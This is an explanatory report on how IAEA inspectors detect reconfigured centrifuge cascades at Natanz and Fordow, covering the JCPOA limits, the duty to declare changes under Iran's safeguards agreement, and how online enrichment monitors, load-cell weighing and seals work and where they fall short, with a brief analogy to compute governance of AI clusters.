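# Detecting reconfigured centrifuge cascades at Natanz and Fordow, and the comparison with reconfigured AI clusters

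## Centrifuge cascades, the JCPOA limits and the duty to declare changes

A uranium enrichment plant increases the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Uranium enriched to a few percent is fuel for power stations, and at about 90% it is material for a bomb. Commercial plants now use gas centrifuges, and the same centrifuges can make either product, depending on how the operator connects and runs them. Reconfiguration means changing the piping or operation without adding centrifuges.

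The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, looked for reconfigured centrifuge cascades at Natanz and Fordow in Iran. It had unusually wide powers there while Iran was carrying out the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Data centers present a comparable problem because the chips that answer users' requests to an AI model can also train a new one. Anyone who wanted to limit large training jobs would have to tell the two uses apart, and the building's appearance would be little help.

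### What the pipes do

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, two isotopes that differ in mass but hardly at all in chemistry. The enrichment level is the percentage of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to less than 20% is low-enriched, and uranium at 20% or more is highly enriched. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to 2–5%.

Uranium isotopes are hard to separate chemically, so enrichment plants separate them by mass, using a gas. The gas is uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a white solid at room temperature that turns to vapor with mild heating. Fluorine has only one natural isotope, so any difference in mass between two UF6 molecules comes from the uranium. A centrifuge is a hollow upright cylinder that an electric motor spins at very high speed inside an airless casing. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, and fixed tubes draw off two streams, one slightly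 richer in uranium-235 than the feed gas and one slightly poorer. *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics* (Whitaker, 2019), written for new IAEA inspectors, explains that one centrifuge is not enough because it changes the isotope mix too little and handles too little gas.

Centrifuges piped together to work side by side on the same gas form a stage, which raises the quantity of gas enriched. Stages connected in series form a cascade, which raises the enrichment level because each stage sends its richer stream forward to the next stage and its poorer stream back to the previous one. Headers and sub-headers are the pipes that collect gas from many centrifuges or stages and carry it into, through or out of a cascade.

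Large plants run many small cascades instead of one big one. According to Whitaker, operators do this for ordinary commercial reasons. They can repair one cascade while the others keep running, and different groups of cascades can make different products for different customers. This flexibility is also why the piping matters to inspectors. Cascades in parallel take the same feed and deliver the same product, so extra cascades yield more uranium at the same enrichment level. If the operator feeds the output of one cascade into another, the gas is enriched further, but there is less of it. Cascade interconnection is the way the outputs and inputs of two or more cascades are joined.

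None of this needs a different kind of centrifuge. The machines in a cascade are physically identical, and Whitaker warns that nobody can tell the enrichment level or gas flow in a machine by looking at it. The visible differences can be in the pipework around the machines and in any equipment that doesn't belong there. For example, Whitaker would not expect to find UF6 cylinders or portable carts for feeding and withdrawing gas in a finished hall that is running normally.

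### Why a change at high enrichment matters more

Enrichment consists largely of removing uranium-238. In natural uranium, about 7 atoms in every 1,000 are uranium-235. If those 7 atoms stay together as the enrichment level rises, the number of uranium-238 atoms left with them falls as follows.

| Enrichment level | Atoms of uranium-238 for every 7 of uranium-235 |
|---|---|
| Natural (about 0.7%) | about 993 |
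| 5% | 133 |
| 20% | 28 |
| 60% | under 5 |
| 90% | under 1 |

Percentages alone are misleading. Enriching natural uranium to 5% removes 860 of the 993 atoms, while the seemingly larger step from 60% to 90% removes about 4. A count of atoms is not an exact measure of a plant's work, which also depends on how much uranium-235 the operator leaves in the waste. But it does show that most of the effort goes into the low end of the scale and that highly enriched uranium comes in small amounts. A plant that starts from material at 20% or 60% has far less gas to move than one that starts from natural uranium, so a modest change to a few cascades can have consequences that the same change at the low end would not.

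The IAEA's detection targets reflect this. Durst, McGinnis and colleagues (2009) restate them for engineers who design enrichment plants in *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*. For low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium, inspectors aim to detect within a year the diversion of an amount containing 75 kg of uranium-235. For highly enriched uranium, the targets are 25 kg and one month. An inspection routine that suits a plant making reactor fuel is therefore too slow once the operator switches to highly enriched uranium, and inspectors need to know of the switch before they can speed up.

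### What the 2015 deal fixed in place

In July 2015, Iran agreed to the JCPOA with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, accepting limits on its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. *Annex I*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), sets out the technical limits, most of which applied from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016.

Natanz has a main plant, the Fuel Enrichment Plant (FEP), and a smaller pilot plant for research, the PFEP. Iran agreed that for 10 years it would run no more than 5,060 first-generation (IR-1) centrifuges at the FEP, in no more than 30 cascades "in their current configurations". For 15 years it would not enrich uranium above 3.67%. The wording on configurations matters as much as the numbers, because a limit on machines alone would have left Iran free to rearrange all 5,060 of them. Iran also had to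 remove the surplus centrifuges and the pipework that served them, including sub-headers and valves, and store everything in a hall at Natanz where the IAEA could monitor it.

Iran agreed not to enrich uranium or hold nuclear material at the Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant (FFEP) for 15 years. It could keep no more than 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges there, in one of the plant's two wings. Two cascades were to switch to making stable isotopes, with most of their UF6 pipework going into storage. Four others could keep their equipment, except for the pipework "that enables crossover tandem connections", which lets one cascade work together with another. Iran was to remove the centrifuges, pipework and feed stations from the second wing.

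At the pilot plant, Iran was to keep testing newer centrifuges with UF6. For 10 years, it had to weld the pipes from its IR-6 and IR-8 test cascades so that the enriched and depleted streams flowed back together. (The IR-6 is a later and more powerful machine than the IR-1.) Iran could then measure how well a centrifuge separated isotopes without being left with any enriched uranium to collect. It also had to remove the rotors from one old IR-1 cascade and inject epoxy resin into the sub-headers.

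Later events at Fordow show why negotiators took this trouble. *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), an IAEA report to the agency's governing board dated 22 November 2022, describes what inspectors found there that day. Iran was using up to 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges, the number in the deal, in three pairs of interconnected cascades to enrich uranium up to 20%. It was also using a pair of interconnected IR-6 cascades to enrich uranium up to 60%. Having any IR-6 centrifuges at Fordow breached the deal, but an inspector who only counted the IR-1s would have found nothing wrong with them.

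### What became of the deal

By the time of that report, the JCPOA had deteriorated. The US Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) traces the decline. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. Until July 2019, the IAEA and the other governments reported that Iran was complying. From that month, inspectors found Iran exceeding one limit after another, and in November 2019 Iran began to enrich uranium at Fordow again. In February 2021 it stopped carrying out the deal's extra monitoring measures, and in June 2022 the IAEA removed its JCPOA cameras and other monitoring equipment at Iran's request.

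On 28 August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom invoked "snapback", a procedure for restoring the UN Security Council resolutions that the JCPOA had ended. The resolutions and their sanctions returned on 27 September. China, Iran and Russia reject the restoration, arguing that the three European governments had no standing to invoke the procedure because they had themselves stopped performing their part of the deal. The Congressional Research Service nevertheless treats the JCPOA as effectively no longer in force.

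### The older duty to declare

Iran also has safeguards obligations that have outlasted the deal. It is a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires states without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Iran concluded its agreement (INFCIRC/214) in 1974, and it lasts as long as Iran remains in the treaty. The agreement does not limit the number of centrifuges or the level of enrichment. Under this agreement alone, Iran may enrich to 60% if it declares the plant and the material and lets inspectors check them.

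A state begins declaring a plant with a form, the design information questionnaire (DIQ), whose contents follow Article 43 of the agreement. The state gives the plant's purpose, capacity and location, describes how nuclear material flows through the plant and where the important equipment stands, and sets out how the operator accounts for the material. Durst and colleagues explain that usually the operator fills in the form, with help from the plant's designer, and the national nuclear authority sends it to the IAEA in Vienna.

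IAEA staff then examine the form. Under Article 46, the agency uses the design information to choose where to measure flows and stocks and where to put seals and cameras. The inspection scheme therefore depends on the state's own description of the plant. If the operator later sends gas by a route missing from that description, the inspectors' instruments may work perfectly but be in the wrong place.

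For this reason the agency also carries out design information verification (DIV), in which inspectors visit the plant and compare the building and its equipment with the declared design. Article 48 gives them the right to make these visits. According to Durst and colleagues, the visits are frequent during construction, sometimes monthly, and the agency re-examines the design information at least once a year after that. The layout of an enrichment plant is commercially sensitive and can help others to build one, so the usual compromise is to keep drawings and photographs at the plant, in a secure container under the joint seal of the IAEA and the national authorities.

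Article 45 is the rule that bears most directly on reconfiguration. If Iran modifies a plant in a way that is relevant for safeguards, it must give the IAEA the new design information "sufficiently in advance for the safeguards procedures to be adjusted when necessary". The article does not specify a number of days.

In the IAEA's view, Iran has failed that test more than once. In February 2010 Yukiya Amano, then the agency's Director General, reported that Iran's decision to enrich uranium to 20% was clearly relevant for safeguards and that notice had come too late for inspectors to adjust their procedures. The report of November 2022 describes a similar case. In a letter that reached the agency on 19 November, Iran said that it intended to produce uranium enriched up to 60% at Fordow and that an updated DIQ was available at the plant. Inspectors examined the DIQ the next day and found that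 it described a new mode of operation, in which the two IR-6 cascades would be interconnected. Two days after that, inspectors found the cascades already running in this way. The IAEA "again reminded" Iran of its duty to give notice in time and said that it would increase its own checks at Fordow.

### The dispute over Code 3.1

A separate dispute, ongoing since 2007, concerns how early Iran must tell the IAEA about a new plant. The safeguards agreement leaves such details to "subsidiary arrangements" between the two sides. The original Code 3.1 of these arrangements required a state to supply design information 180 days before it brought nuclear material into a new plant, so a state could build almost the whole plant without telling the IAEA. Modified Code 3.1, which Iran accepted in February 2003, requires the information when the state decides to build or authorizes construction.

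In March 2007 Iran announced that it was suspending the modified code and returning to the 180-day rule. Two and a half years later it disclosed Fordow, then under construction near Qom, and maintained that the disclosure was not late under the 180-day rule. It resumed applying the modified code in January 2016 under the JCPOA and stopped again in February 2021.

Iran's reasons have changed. At first, according to South Asian Voices' *Iran's Tryst with the Modified Code 3.1*, officials argued that the Iranian parliament had never ratified the modified code, and one called it "merely a suggestion". Iran's mission made a more careful argument in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024), a note that the agency circulated at Iran's request. There, the mission treats the modified code as one of the voluntary measures Iran accepted in the JCPOA.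 Paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal allow Iran to stop performing its commitments, in whole or in part, if sanctions return or the other parties fail to meet their commitments. The mission argues that Iran was entitled to stop because the United States had left the deal and the Europeans had not delivered the promised relief.

The IAEA bases its answer on Article 39 of the safeguards agreement, under which the two sides may change the subsidiary arrangements "by agreement". The Carnegie Endowment (2009), a think tank that examined the question when Fordow came to light, quotes the agency's position that Iran cannot modify the arrangements on its own and that the agreement has no mechanism for suspending them. On Carnegie's reading, Iran was therefore in non-compliance over Fordow even if it decided to build the plant only after March 2007.

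The agency has the stronger textual argument. Iran accepted the modified code twelve years before the JCPOA, so a right to stop performing JCPOA commitments does not obviously cover it. In paragraph 65 of Annex I, Iran also undertook to implement the code for as long as the Safeguards Agreement stays in force, not for as long as the deal does. Iran can fairly say that the consequences of not applying the code have never been clear. In March 2009 the IAEA's own legal adviser called Iran's refusal to supply design information for two reactors inconsistent with its obligations under the subsidiary arrangements, but found it difficult to conclude that the refusal in itself breached the safeguards agreement. The agency's board has criticized Iran's conduct in several resolutions, but according to the Congressional Research Service it has never made a formal finding of non-compliance on this point.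 One of the UN resolutions that have returned, from 2010, also requires Iran to apply the modified code, but this helps the agency's case only with governments that accept that the resolutions are back.

Much of this dispute does not apply to a plant that already exists. Article 45 is part of the Safeguards Agreement itself, and Iran's mission says that Iran continues to fulfill that agreement, in the same note where it defends the suspension of Code 3.1. So by Iran's own account of the law, it must declare a relevant change to the cascades at Natanz or Fordow before making it.

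### Four cases that are easy to confuse

News reports about Iran's program often run together several things that an inspector has to keep apart. Each has its own test.

| Case | Question that settles it | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a JCPOA limit | Has Iran gone beyond what Annex I permits? | The 2015 deal |
| Declared change | Did Iran report the change in advance, and does the plant match the updated DIQ? | Safeguards Agreement, Article 45 |
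| Undeclared change | Does the plant, or the way Iran runs it, differ from the latest DIQ? | Safeguards Agreement, Article 45 |
| Diversion | Has nuclear material gone to weapons, or to a purpose nobody can establish? | Safeguards Agreement, Article 28 |

A plant can be in one of these situations without being in the others. Iran's production of uranium enriched to 60% at Fordow in November 2022 was far outside the JCPOA limits, but Iran had declared it, though late. Because the rule depends on advance warning, the late notice puts that episode somewhere between a declared and an undeclared change. In January 2023, inspectors found the two IR-6 cascades at Fordow running in a way that did not match the DIQ, and Director General Rafael Grossi reported that Iran had acted contrary to its Safeguards Agreement. Iran had already declared enrichment up to 60% at the plant, but not this way of operating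 the cascades.

An operator can divert uranium without changing the plant. If it left every pipe as declared and took away a cylinder of low-enriched UF6 at night, a DIV the next morning would find nothing. Inspectors could detect the loss by weighing the cylinders, measuring the enrichment level and comparing the totals with the operator's records. Article 29 of the agreement therefore makes material accountancy the measure "of fundamental importance", with seals and cameras in support. An operator can also reconnect cascades without permission and still present every kilogram of uranium for weighing. In their list of what inspectors try to detect, Durst and colleagues put this under misuse of the plant, separate from diversion, and specifically mention reconfiguration of the cascade hall.

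A breach of a JCPOA limit in front of inspectors is a political problem, and governments can see how large it is. An undeclared change may be physically small, but it casts doubt on the design information that the rest of the inspection scheme depends on. Such a change is not evidence of diversion, but inspectors have to recheck what they thought they knew about the plant and ask how long the discrepancy had been there.

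All the questions in the table, except the first half of the second, require someone to look at the plant or its material, and the IAEA has mostly been unable to do so since the summer of 2025. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the agency that it intended to set up a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and that the design information was available there for examination. Inspectors planned to go the next day, but Israel began its attack on Iran that morning and the agency called off the visit. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Iran had not let inspectors return to the bombed sites since. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

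The IAEA has not verified the declared plant at Isfahan. In June 2026 Grossi reported that the agency did not know exactly where the plant was, whether it held nuclear material or whether any enrichment had taken place there. The agency still had not been inside by November, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

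## What online enrichment monitors measure

While the IAEA still had full access to Natanz, it could follow the enrichment level there without keeping an inspector in the plant. In January 2016, just before Implementation Day, it fitted the Fuel Enrichment Plant with an online enrichment monitor (OLEM), the first used for safeguards at any plant. An OLEM is a sealed instrument that continuously measures the enrichment level of gas flowing in a pipe. The IAEA used it to check that Iran stayed at or below 3.67%. Until then, inspectors had to ship samples to laboratories in Austria, and according to the IAEA a result could take three weeks or longer. Inspectors aim to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month, so waiting for a result would use up most of that time.

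Oak Ridge and Los Alamos National Laboratories developed the instrument with help from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). According to *OLEM* (2016), a note from the NNSA, the US agency behind the project, the laboratories first intended it to monitor an agreement with Russia on diluting highly enriched uranium.

### Where the monitor sits

*On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5” Sch40 SS Pipe* (March-Leuba, Garner and colleagues, 2016) describes how several cascades release their gas into one header pipe at a pressure of a few Torr. (The atmosphere at sea level is about 760 Torr.) A pump raises the pressure to around 40 Torr and pushes the gas towards a cylinder. The OLEM sits between the pump and the cylinder. An older IAEA instrument, the CEMO, sat before the pump on the pipe of a single cascade and indicated only whether that cascade was producing highly enriched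 uranium.

Gas is denser after the pump, so it gives off more gamma rays and the monitor can measure it better. Operators also object less to the IAEA reading the pressure there, because pressures closer to the centrifuges can reveal trade secrets. *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues, 2016) adds that technicians can install and service an instrument more easily outside the cascade hall.

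The disadvantage is that the monitor measures a mixture of gas from several cascades. If four cascades deliver equal amounts of gas at 4% enrichment and one of them rises to 6%, the gas in the shared header rises from 4% to 4.5%, and the reading alone does not show which cascade changed.

### What it records

Uranium-235 emits gamma rays, most of them at 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV). A sodium iodide crystal beside the pipe detects them, and a collimator, a shield with an opening in it, blocks most radiation from elsewhere. The software counts gamma rays in a band around 186 keV, or in a wider band that includes a second uranium-235 line at 143 keV. It ignores the strong X-rays near 100 keV because their intensity depends on the density of uranium-235 multiplied by the density of all the uranium, which would distort the result.

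The count alone doesn't give the enrichment level, because a larger quantity of gas also contains more uranium-235. The OLEM therefore also calculates the density of the gas from its pressure and temperature. The pressure reading comes from an IAEA sensor or from a device that reads the operator's gauge. The temperature sensors sit on the outside of the pipe, under insulation, so that they measure the temperature of the gas rather than that of the room. In the Oak Ridge set-up, the instrument read pressure and temperature about every 10 seconds and averaged the readings over the 10 minutes it took to collect each gamma-ray spectrum.

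The monitoring system at Natanz had several protections against an operator falsifying its results. The IAEA put every component in a sealed box, ran the cables between boxes through special tubing and used a paint that shows attempts at tampering. A computer in a sealed cabinet did the calculations, stored the results and encrypted the data it sent, and the system could run on batteries. It needed no radioactive source and did not touch the gas, so the operator had little reason to complain that it interfered with the plant.

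### From counts to an enrichment level

March-Leuba and colleagues give the relation as

E = K × (R − B) / ρ

E is the enrichment level in percent, R the number of counts per second, B the background (counts that do not come from the gas) and ρ the density of the gas. K is a constant that depends on the pipe, the detector and the band of energies, and the laboratory has to measure it. At these low pressures, density is very nearly proportional to pressure divided by absolute temperature:

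ρ ∝ P / T

The Oak Ridge team measured K at about 0.211 for a 1.5-inch stainless steel pipe and the wider energy band, with density in kilograms per cubic meter. The following table uses that constant for UF6 at 25 °C.

| Case | Pressure (Torr) | Density (kg/m³) | Counts per second, less background | Enrichment level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 0.38 | 6.6 | 3.67% |
| Pressure doubles | 40 | 0.76 | 13.2 | 3.67% |
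| Enrichment level rises | 40 | 0.76 | 17.9 | 5% |

When the pressure doubles, the count rate and the density both double, so the calculated enrichment level doesn't change. In the third case, the pressure stays at 40 Torr but the count rate rises by more than a third, to 17.9 counts per second, which only a higher enrichment level can explain. Without the pressure sensor, an inspector could not tell this case from a harmless rise in pressure, because gas enriched to 3.67% would give the same count rate at about 54 Torr.

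The relation also shows how sensor errors affect the result. Near room temperature, a 3 °C error in the temperature reading changes the result by about 1%. The pressure in the Oak Ridge tests was uncertain by about 1 Torr, or 2.5% at 40 Torr and about 16% at 6 Torr.

### Uranium on the pipe wall

Over time, solid uranium builds up on the inside of the pipe. It emits the same 186 keV gamma rays as the gas, so the two are impossible to tell apart by their gamma rays (Ely, Guerrero and colleagues, 2021, *Advancing The On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) Capability*). *Modeling and Analysis Methods for an On-line Enrichment Monitor* (Smith, Jarman and colleagues, 2016) calls this the key challenge of the measurement.

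If deposits added 1.3 counts per second to the first two cases in the table and nobody corrected for them, the OLEM would read about 4.4% at 20 Torr and 4.0% at 40 Torr, although the gas was at 3.67% in both. Iran would appear to have exceeded the JCPOA limit when it had not. The error is larger at low pressure because the deposits add the same signal however little gas is in the pipe.

That difference also lets an analyst correct for background. Between 20 and 40 Torr, the total count rate rises by 6.6, from 7.9 to 14.5 counts per second. Extending the line back to zero pressure, where there would be no gas, leaves 1.3 counts per second, which must be background. The OLEM software does the same by fitting a straight line to many readings. Header pressure changes whenever the operator attaches or removes a cylinder, so ordinary plant operation provides the variation the method needs.

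The method fails if the pressure hardly changes. Where the pressure is that steady, the OLEM can use a fixed background, which the analyst calculates from a single reading and the operator's declared enrichment level. This check is weaker because an error in that declaration would carry into the background and make later readings look correct. Inspectors can guard against this by sending a gas sample to a laboratory when they set the background. The IAEA continued some sampling at Natanz because laboratory results are also more precise.

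PNNL is developing a replacement for the OLEM, the UF6 Gas Enrichment Sensor (UGES), mainly to deal with deposits. Instead of the OLEM's single detector, it has an array of smaller cadmium zinc telluride detectors behind two kinds of collimator. Gas fills the pipe while deposits lie on its wall, so the detectors behind each kind of collimator receive a different mix of signals from the two. The software can then solve for both at once, without waiting for the pressure to change. According to PNNL's *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (2026), the prototype weighs less than 30 pounds, about half as much as the OLEM. The team had tested it in the laboratory and had begun work at a test site in the United Kingdom, where deposits were to build up over the following months. As of January 2026, the team still hoped to see it used in a working plant.

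### How precise it is

The Oak Ridge team ran its tests over two weeks in August 2014, circulating UF6 through a closed loop of pipe at five enrichment levels, from natural uranium to 93.7%, and at several pressures. It set the constant K from the data at 4.62%, which were the most consistent, and checked it against the other four levels. The results agreed across the range, although the 93.7% gas was at low pressure, where the pressure error matters most.

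The uncertainty in K was between 1.3% and 2.6%, depending on how the software processed the spectrum. These are relative errors, so they amount to less than 0.1 of a percentage point at 3.67% enrichment and between 0.8 and 1.6 points at 60%. The team also gave the software 100 hours of simulated data for gas at 5% enrichment, with a background that changed during the run. The averages were between 4.98% and 5.01%, with a spread below 1%.

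These are good results for detecting a move from 3.67% to 5%, let alone to 20%. However, they come from a laboratory loop and a simulation, and enrichment is harder to measure in a plant with years of deposits in its pipes. Long measurements can also hide brief changes. If gas at 60% rose to 80% for one minute at constant pressure, the average over 10 minutes would be 62%, which is close to the range of ordinary error. Inspectors can shorten the interval, but each reading then has fewer counts and a larger random error.

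### Which reconfigurations it would reveal

A reconfiguration that raises the enrichment level of the final product is the easiest to detect. Going from 3.67% to 20% multiplies the count rate at a given density by more than five, a much larger change than any of the errors described above would cause.

The monitor might also record a reconfiguration in progress. An operator who stops a cascade to alter its pipes and then refills it will probably disturb the pressure in the header, and the enrichment level may vary until the flows settle. But routine cylinder changes also cause such disturbances, and Iran attributed fluctuations at Fordow to the start of production and the replacement of a feed cylinder. Inspectors can compare the time of a disturbance with the operator's records and ask what happened then.

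A piping change that keeps the product at the same enrichment level is much harder to detect. At Fordow in January 2023, the two IR-6 cascades still took in gas enriched to up to 5% and produced gas enriched to up to 60%, as Iran had declared, but the connections between them had changed. A monitor on the product pipe would have shown much the same enrichment before and after, apart from any disturbance during the switch. An OLEM measures the gas in one pipe, while a design information questionnaire also covers how the gas got there.

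Monitors on more pipes would narrow this gap. Lebrun and colleagues point out that an OLEM can measure the feed and the tails (the depleted stream) as well as the product. If inspectors also know the weight of each stream, they can calculate a uranium-235 balance. For example, 1,000 kg of natural uranium contains about 7.1 kg of uranium-235. If the plant turns it into 120 kg of product at 4%, the product contains 4.8 kg of uranium-235. The other 2.3 kg should be in the 880 kg of tails, at a concentration of about 0.26%. If the tails monitor showed 0.20%, about half a kilogram of uranium-235 would be missing from the balance. The balance would still not reveal new piping that changed neither the product nor the tails.

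An OLEM on the header also cannot measure gas that someone draws off earlier, inside the cascade hall. To address this, Farrar (2017) proposes placing simple, unpowered radiation detectors, of a kind that hospitals and laboratories buy in bulk, among the centrifuges. In *Proposal for Monitoring Within the Centrifuge Cascades of Uranium Enrichment Facilities*, a paper for a university course, he writes that pressure inside the cascades is too low for the usual enrichment monitors and that inspectors on a short visit cannot trace every pipe by eye.

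Farrar expects operators to object that such a system would intrude on the process, expose trade secrets and raise alarms whenever they disconnect a centrifuge for repair. He answers that the detectors could give a simple qualitative signal, as the CEMO does, and that an alarm would only start an inquiry in which the operator could explain what happened. This is a reasonable answer, but he had not designed or tested a system. A detector that only adds up radiation until someone collects it would also be of little use for determining when a change occurred.

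### Weighing the cylinders

Enrichment plants already weigh their cylinders continuously, using load cells (electronic scales) at the stations where gas enters and leaves. The load cells are outside the cascade hall. *Load cell monitoring in Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Carchon, Dechamp and colleagues) describes how inspectors could use the load cell data to judge whether a plant was running as declared.

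In each short interval, the software subtracts the weight gained by the product and tails cylinders from the weight lost by the feed cylinders. When the plant is running steadily, the result should be close to zero. If somebody is removing gas, the feed cylinders lose more than the others gain, and the total shortfall keeps growing. Weighing therefore covers one of the OLEM's weaknesses, provided that all the feed comes from cylinders on the scales. *Safeguard Analysis of Material Flows in a Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant* (Cleary, Carchon and van der Meer) simulated two ways of diverting material and found that continuous weighing detected both.

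Undeclared operation of the cascades is a different problem, because all the gas fed in may still come out. Delbeke, Howell and colleagues (2008), in *The Real Time Mass Evaluation System as a tool for detection*, simulated a hall of eight identical cascades in which the operator changed the running conditions to raise the enrichment level. The amount of gas inside a cascade changes with these conditions, and different parts of the cascade respond at different speeds, so for a while the weight of gas going in does not match the weight coming out.

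Once the cascades settle, the two flows match again, leaving only a small difference in the amount of gas inside the hall. An inspector who compared totals weeks later could easily overlook it, but continuous weighing would show the mismatch as it happened. In the simulation, the running total stayed out of balance while the undeclared operation lasted and recovered when it ended. A steady diversion would instead leave a growing shortfall. The scales do not measure enrichment levels, but inspectors could use the timing of the mismatch to identify which product cylinders to sample.

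So far this evidence is thin. Delbeke and colleagues added typical load-cell noise to their simulation but could not say whether it would matter in practice, and they wrote that validating the method required data from real plants. Cleary and colleagues had no experimental confirmation either. Delbeke and colleagues also left all the connections between stages unchanged, and Weber and Smith (2019), in *Simulation of Undeclared Operations at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, did not alter the piping. A plant with new pipes might well show a similar mismatch while it filled and settled, but neither study tested that.

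Operators are concerned because detailed weights can reveal how well a plant performs. Garner (2014), in *A Monte Carlo Analysis of Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant*, warns that any system using load-cell data must protect this information.

### Do flexible cascades need continuous monitoring?

Hunt argues in *Integrated Safeguards Concepts for Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plants* that newer cascades can work efficiently at many enrichment levels, and that their designs allow automatic reconfiguration and rapid removal of the gas inside. An operator could therefore make a change and undo it between two inspections. Delbeke and colleagues observe that a cascade settles into a new way of running very quickly compared with the weeks that can pass between random inspections. According to the IAEA, one of Fordow's two IR-6 cascades had modified sub-headers that would make it easier to reconfigure.

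*Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser) considers a large commercial plant whose operator reconfigures one unit to make weapons-grade uranium. It concludes that a set of unattended instruments could detect this quickly enough to prompt the IAEA to follow up.

The argument about speed is convincing. If an operator can reverse a change in days, monthly visits will sometimes miss it, however careful the inspectors are. But the argument supports continuous records in general, and an enrichment monitor supplies only one of them. Hunt suggests that inspectors might also need monitors on valves, electronic seals and mobile video cameras, which would record a change in the route of the gas even when the product stayed the same.

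A commercial plant may legitimately change its enrichment level to fill a customer's order, so a changed reading means little until inspectors compare it with the operator's declaration. Inspectors also need access to the readings. From February 2021 until it removed the OLEM at Natanz in June 2022, the IAEA had no access to the monitor's data and so could not have used it to detect a change during that time.

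### Was a monitor working at Fordow in January 2023?

IAEA reports indicate that no online monitor had been measuring the gas at Fordow when inspectors found the changed connections there on 21 January 2023. The agency's account of the equipment it removed in June 2022 lists a single online enrichment monitor (OLEM), at the main plant at Natanz, which fits the JCPOA's ban on enrichment at Fordow. The clearest evidence is in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), dated 31 May, which records that the agency installed an enrichment monitoring device (EMD) at Fordow "for the first time" in late April and early May 2023, along with another at the pilot plant at Natanz.

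Iran International quoted a senior diplomat as saying that the monitors were on the only centrifuge lines enriching uranium up to 60%. That June, Grossi told the agency's board that they would help inspectors detect variations in enrichment levels "more rapidly" (IAEA, 2023). He said at a press conference that the data would alert the agency to another "oscillation" in real time (Institute for Science and International Security, 2023).

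The two devices could not yet provide real-time warning. In May they were working, but the IAEA had not finished calibrating them. The September edition of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) found that they generally functioned well. However, the agency was still discussing with Iran the technical adjustments and changes to operating procedures it needed before it could bring them fully into service.

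According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the monitors' legal basis was Iran's safeguards agreement and not the JCPOA, so the collapse of the deal did not remove it. In practice, though, the IAEA needed Iran's consent to install them. Its May report lists them among the measures that Iran had allowed "on a voluntary basis" under a joint statement of March 2023.

It is unclear what has become of the monitors. Reuters reported that the June 2025 attacks destroyed or badly damaged the plants at Natanz and Fordow, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that a year later Iran had yet to confirm their condition.

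## Seals, cameras and the loss of continuous monitoring

An enrichment monitor measures the gas in one pipe. The IAEA uses seals and cameras to watch the rest of a plant and equipment in storage. Together, the instruments, seals and cameras give the agency continuity of knowledge, which is an unbroken record of what happened between inspections. The agency had this record for Iran's stored centrifuges from January 2016 to February 2021. It then lost access in stages, and by November 2026 its inspectors could not enter any of the enrichment plants.

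### What a seal records

For more than 40 years, IAEA inspectors have relied on a metal seal to check whether anyone has opened a container between inspections. The inspector passes a wire through the lid or latch and encloses the ends in a small metal cap, which snaps shut. Each seal has a number and unique markings on its inner surfaces, which staff record in advance. At the next inspection, the inspector fits a new seal and takes the old one to Vienna, where staff check that the markings match. Anyone who cut the wire and fitted a copy would have to reproduce those markings. The agency uses about 16,000 of these seals a year, according to its *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7*.

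A metal seal shows whether someone has opened it, but not when, and the agency finds out only after checking the seal in Vienna. Inspectors can check some other seals on the spot, including a newer IAEA design in aluminum and polycarbonate, with patterns etched into its parts, and the COBRA seal, which uses a cable containing many optical fibers. Closing the COBRA seal cuts some of the fibers at random, so light shining through the cable makes a unique pattern. Inspectors photograph this pattern and compare it with a later picture.

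An electronic seal also records the date, time and duration of each opening. It sends pulses of light around a loop of optical fiber at short intervals, and if the loop opens, the light stops arriving. The seal stores the record in an encrypted memory, which inspectors can read remotely. If the record showed that a storeroom was open from 14:10 to 14:50, inspectors would know that someone had 40 minutes inside, but not whether that person took out a length of pipe.

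The IAEA's cameras take still pictures because stills use less battery power than video and are easier to review. The interval between pictures ranges from one second to ten minutes or more. The agency sets shorter intervals in enrichment plants than in storage areas, where heavy items take time to move. Software detects movement in the pictures, and inspectors compare what they see with what the operator declared.

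### What the IAEA watched under the JCPOA

The JCPOA required extensive monitoring by seals and cameras because it took so much equipment out of use. According to the Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21*, Iran cut the number of centrifuges at Natanz from over 16,000 to 5,060 and stored the dismantled machines under IAEA seal. On 16 January 2016, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had put the surplus centrifuges and pipework from Natanz into monitored storage and had removed the connecting pipes at Fordow. A year later, *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran* (Amano, 2017) confirmed that the remaining surplus from Fordow had reached Natanz.

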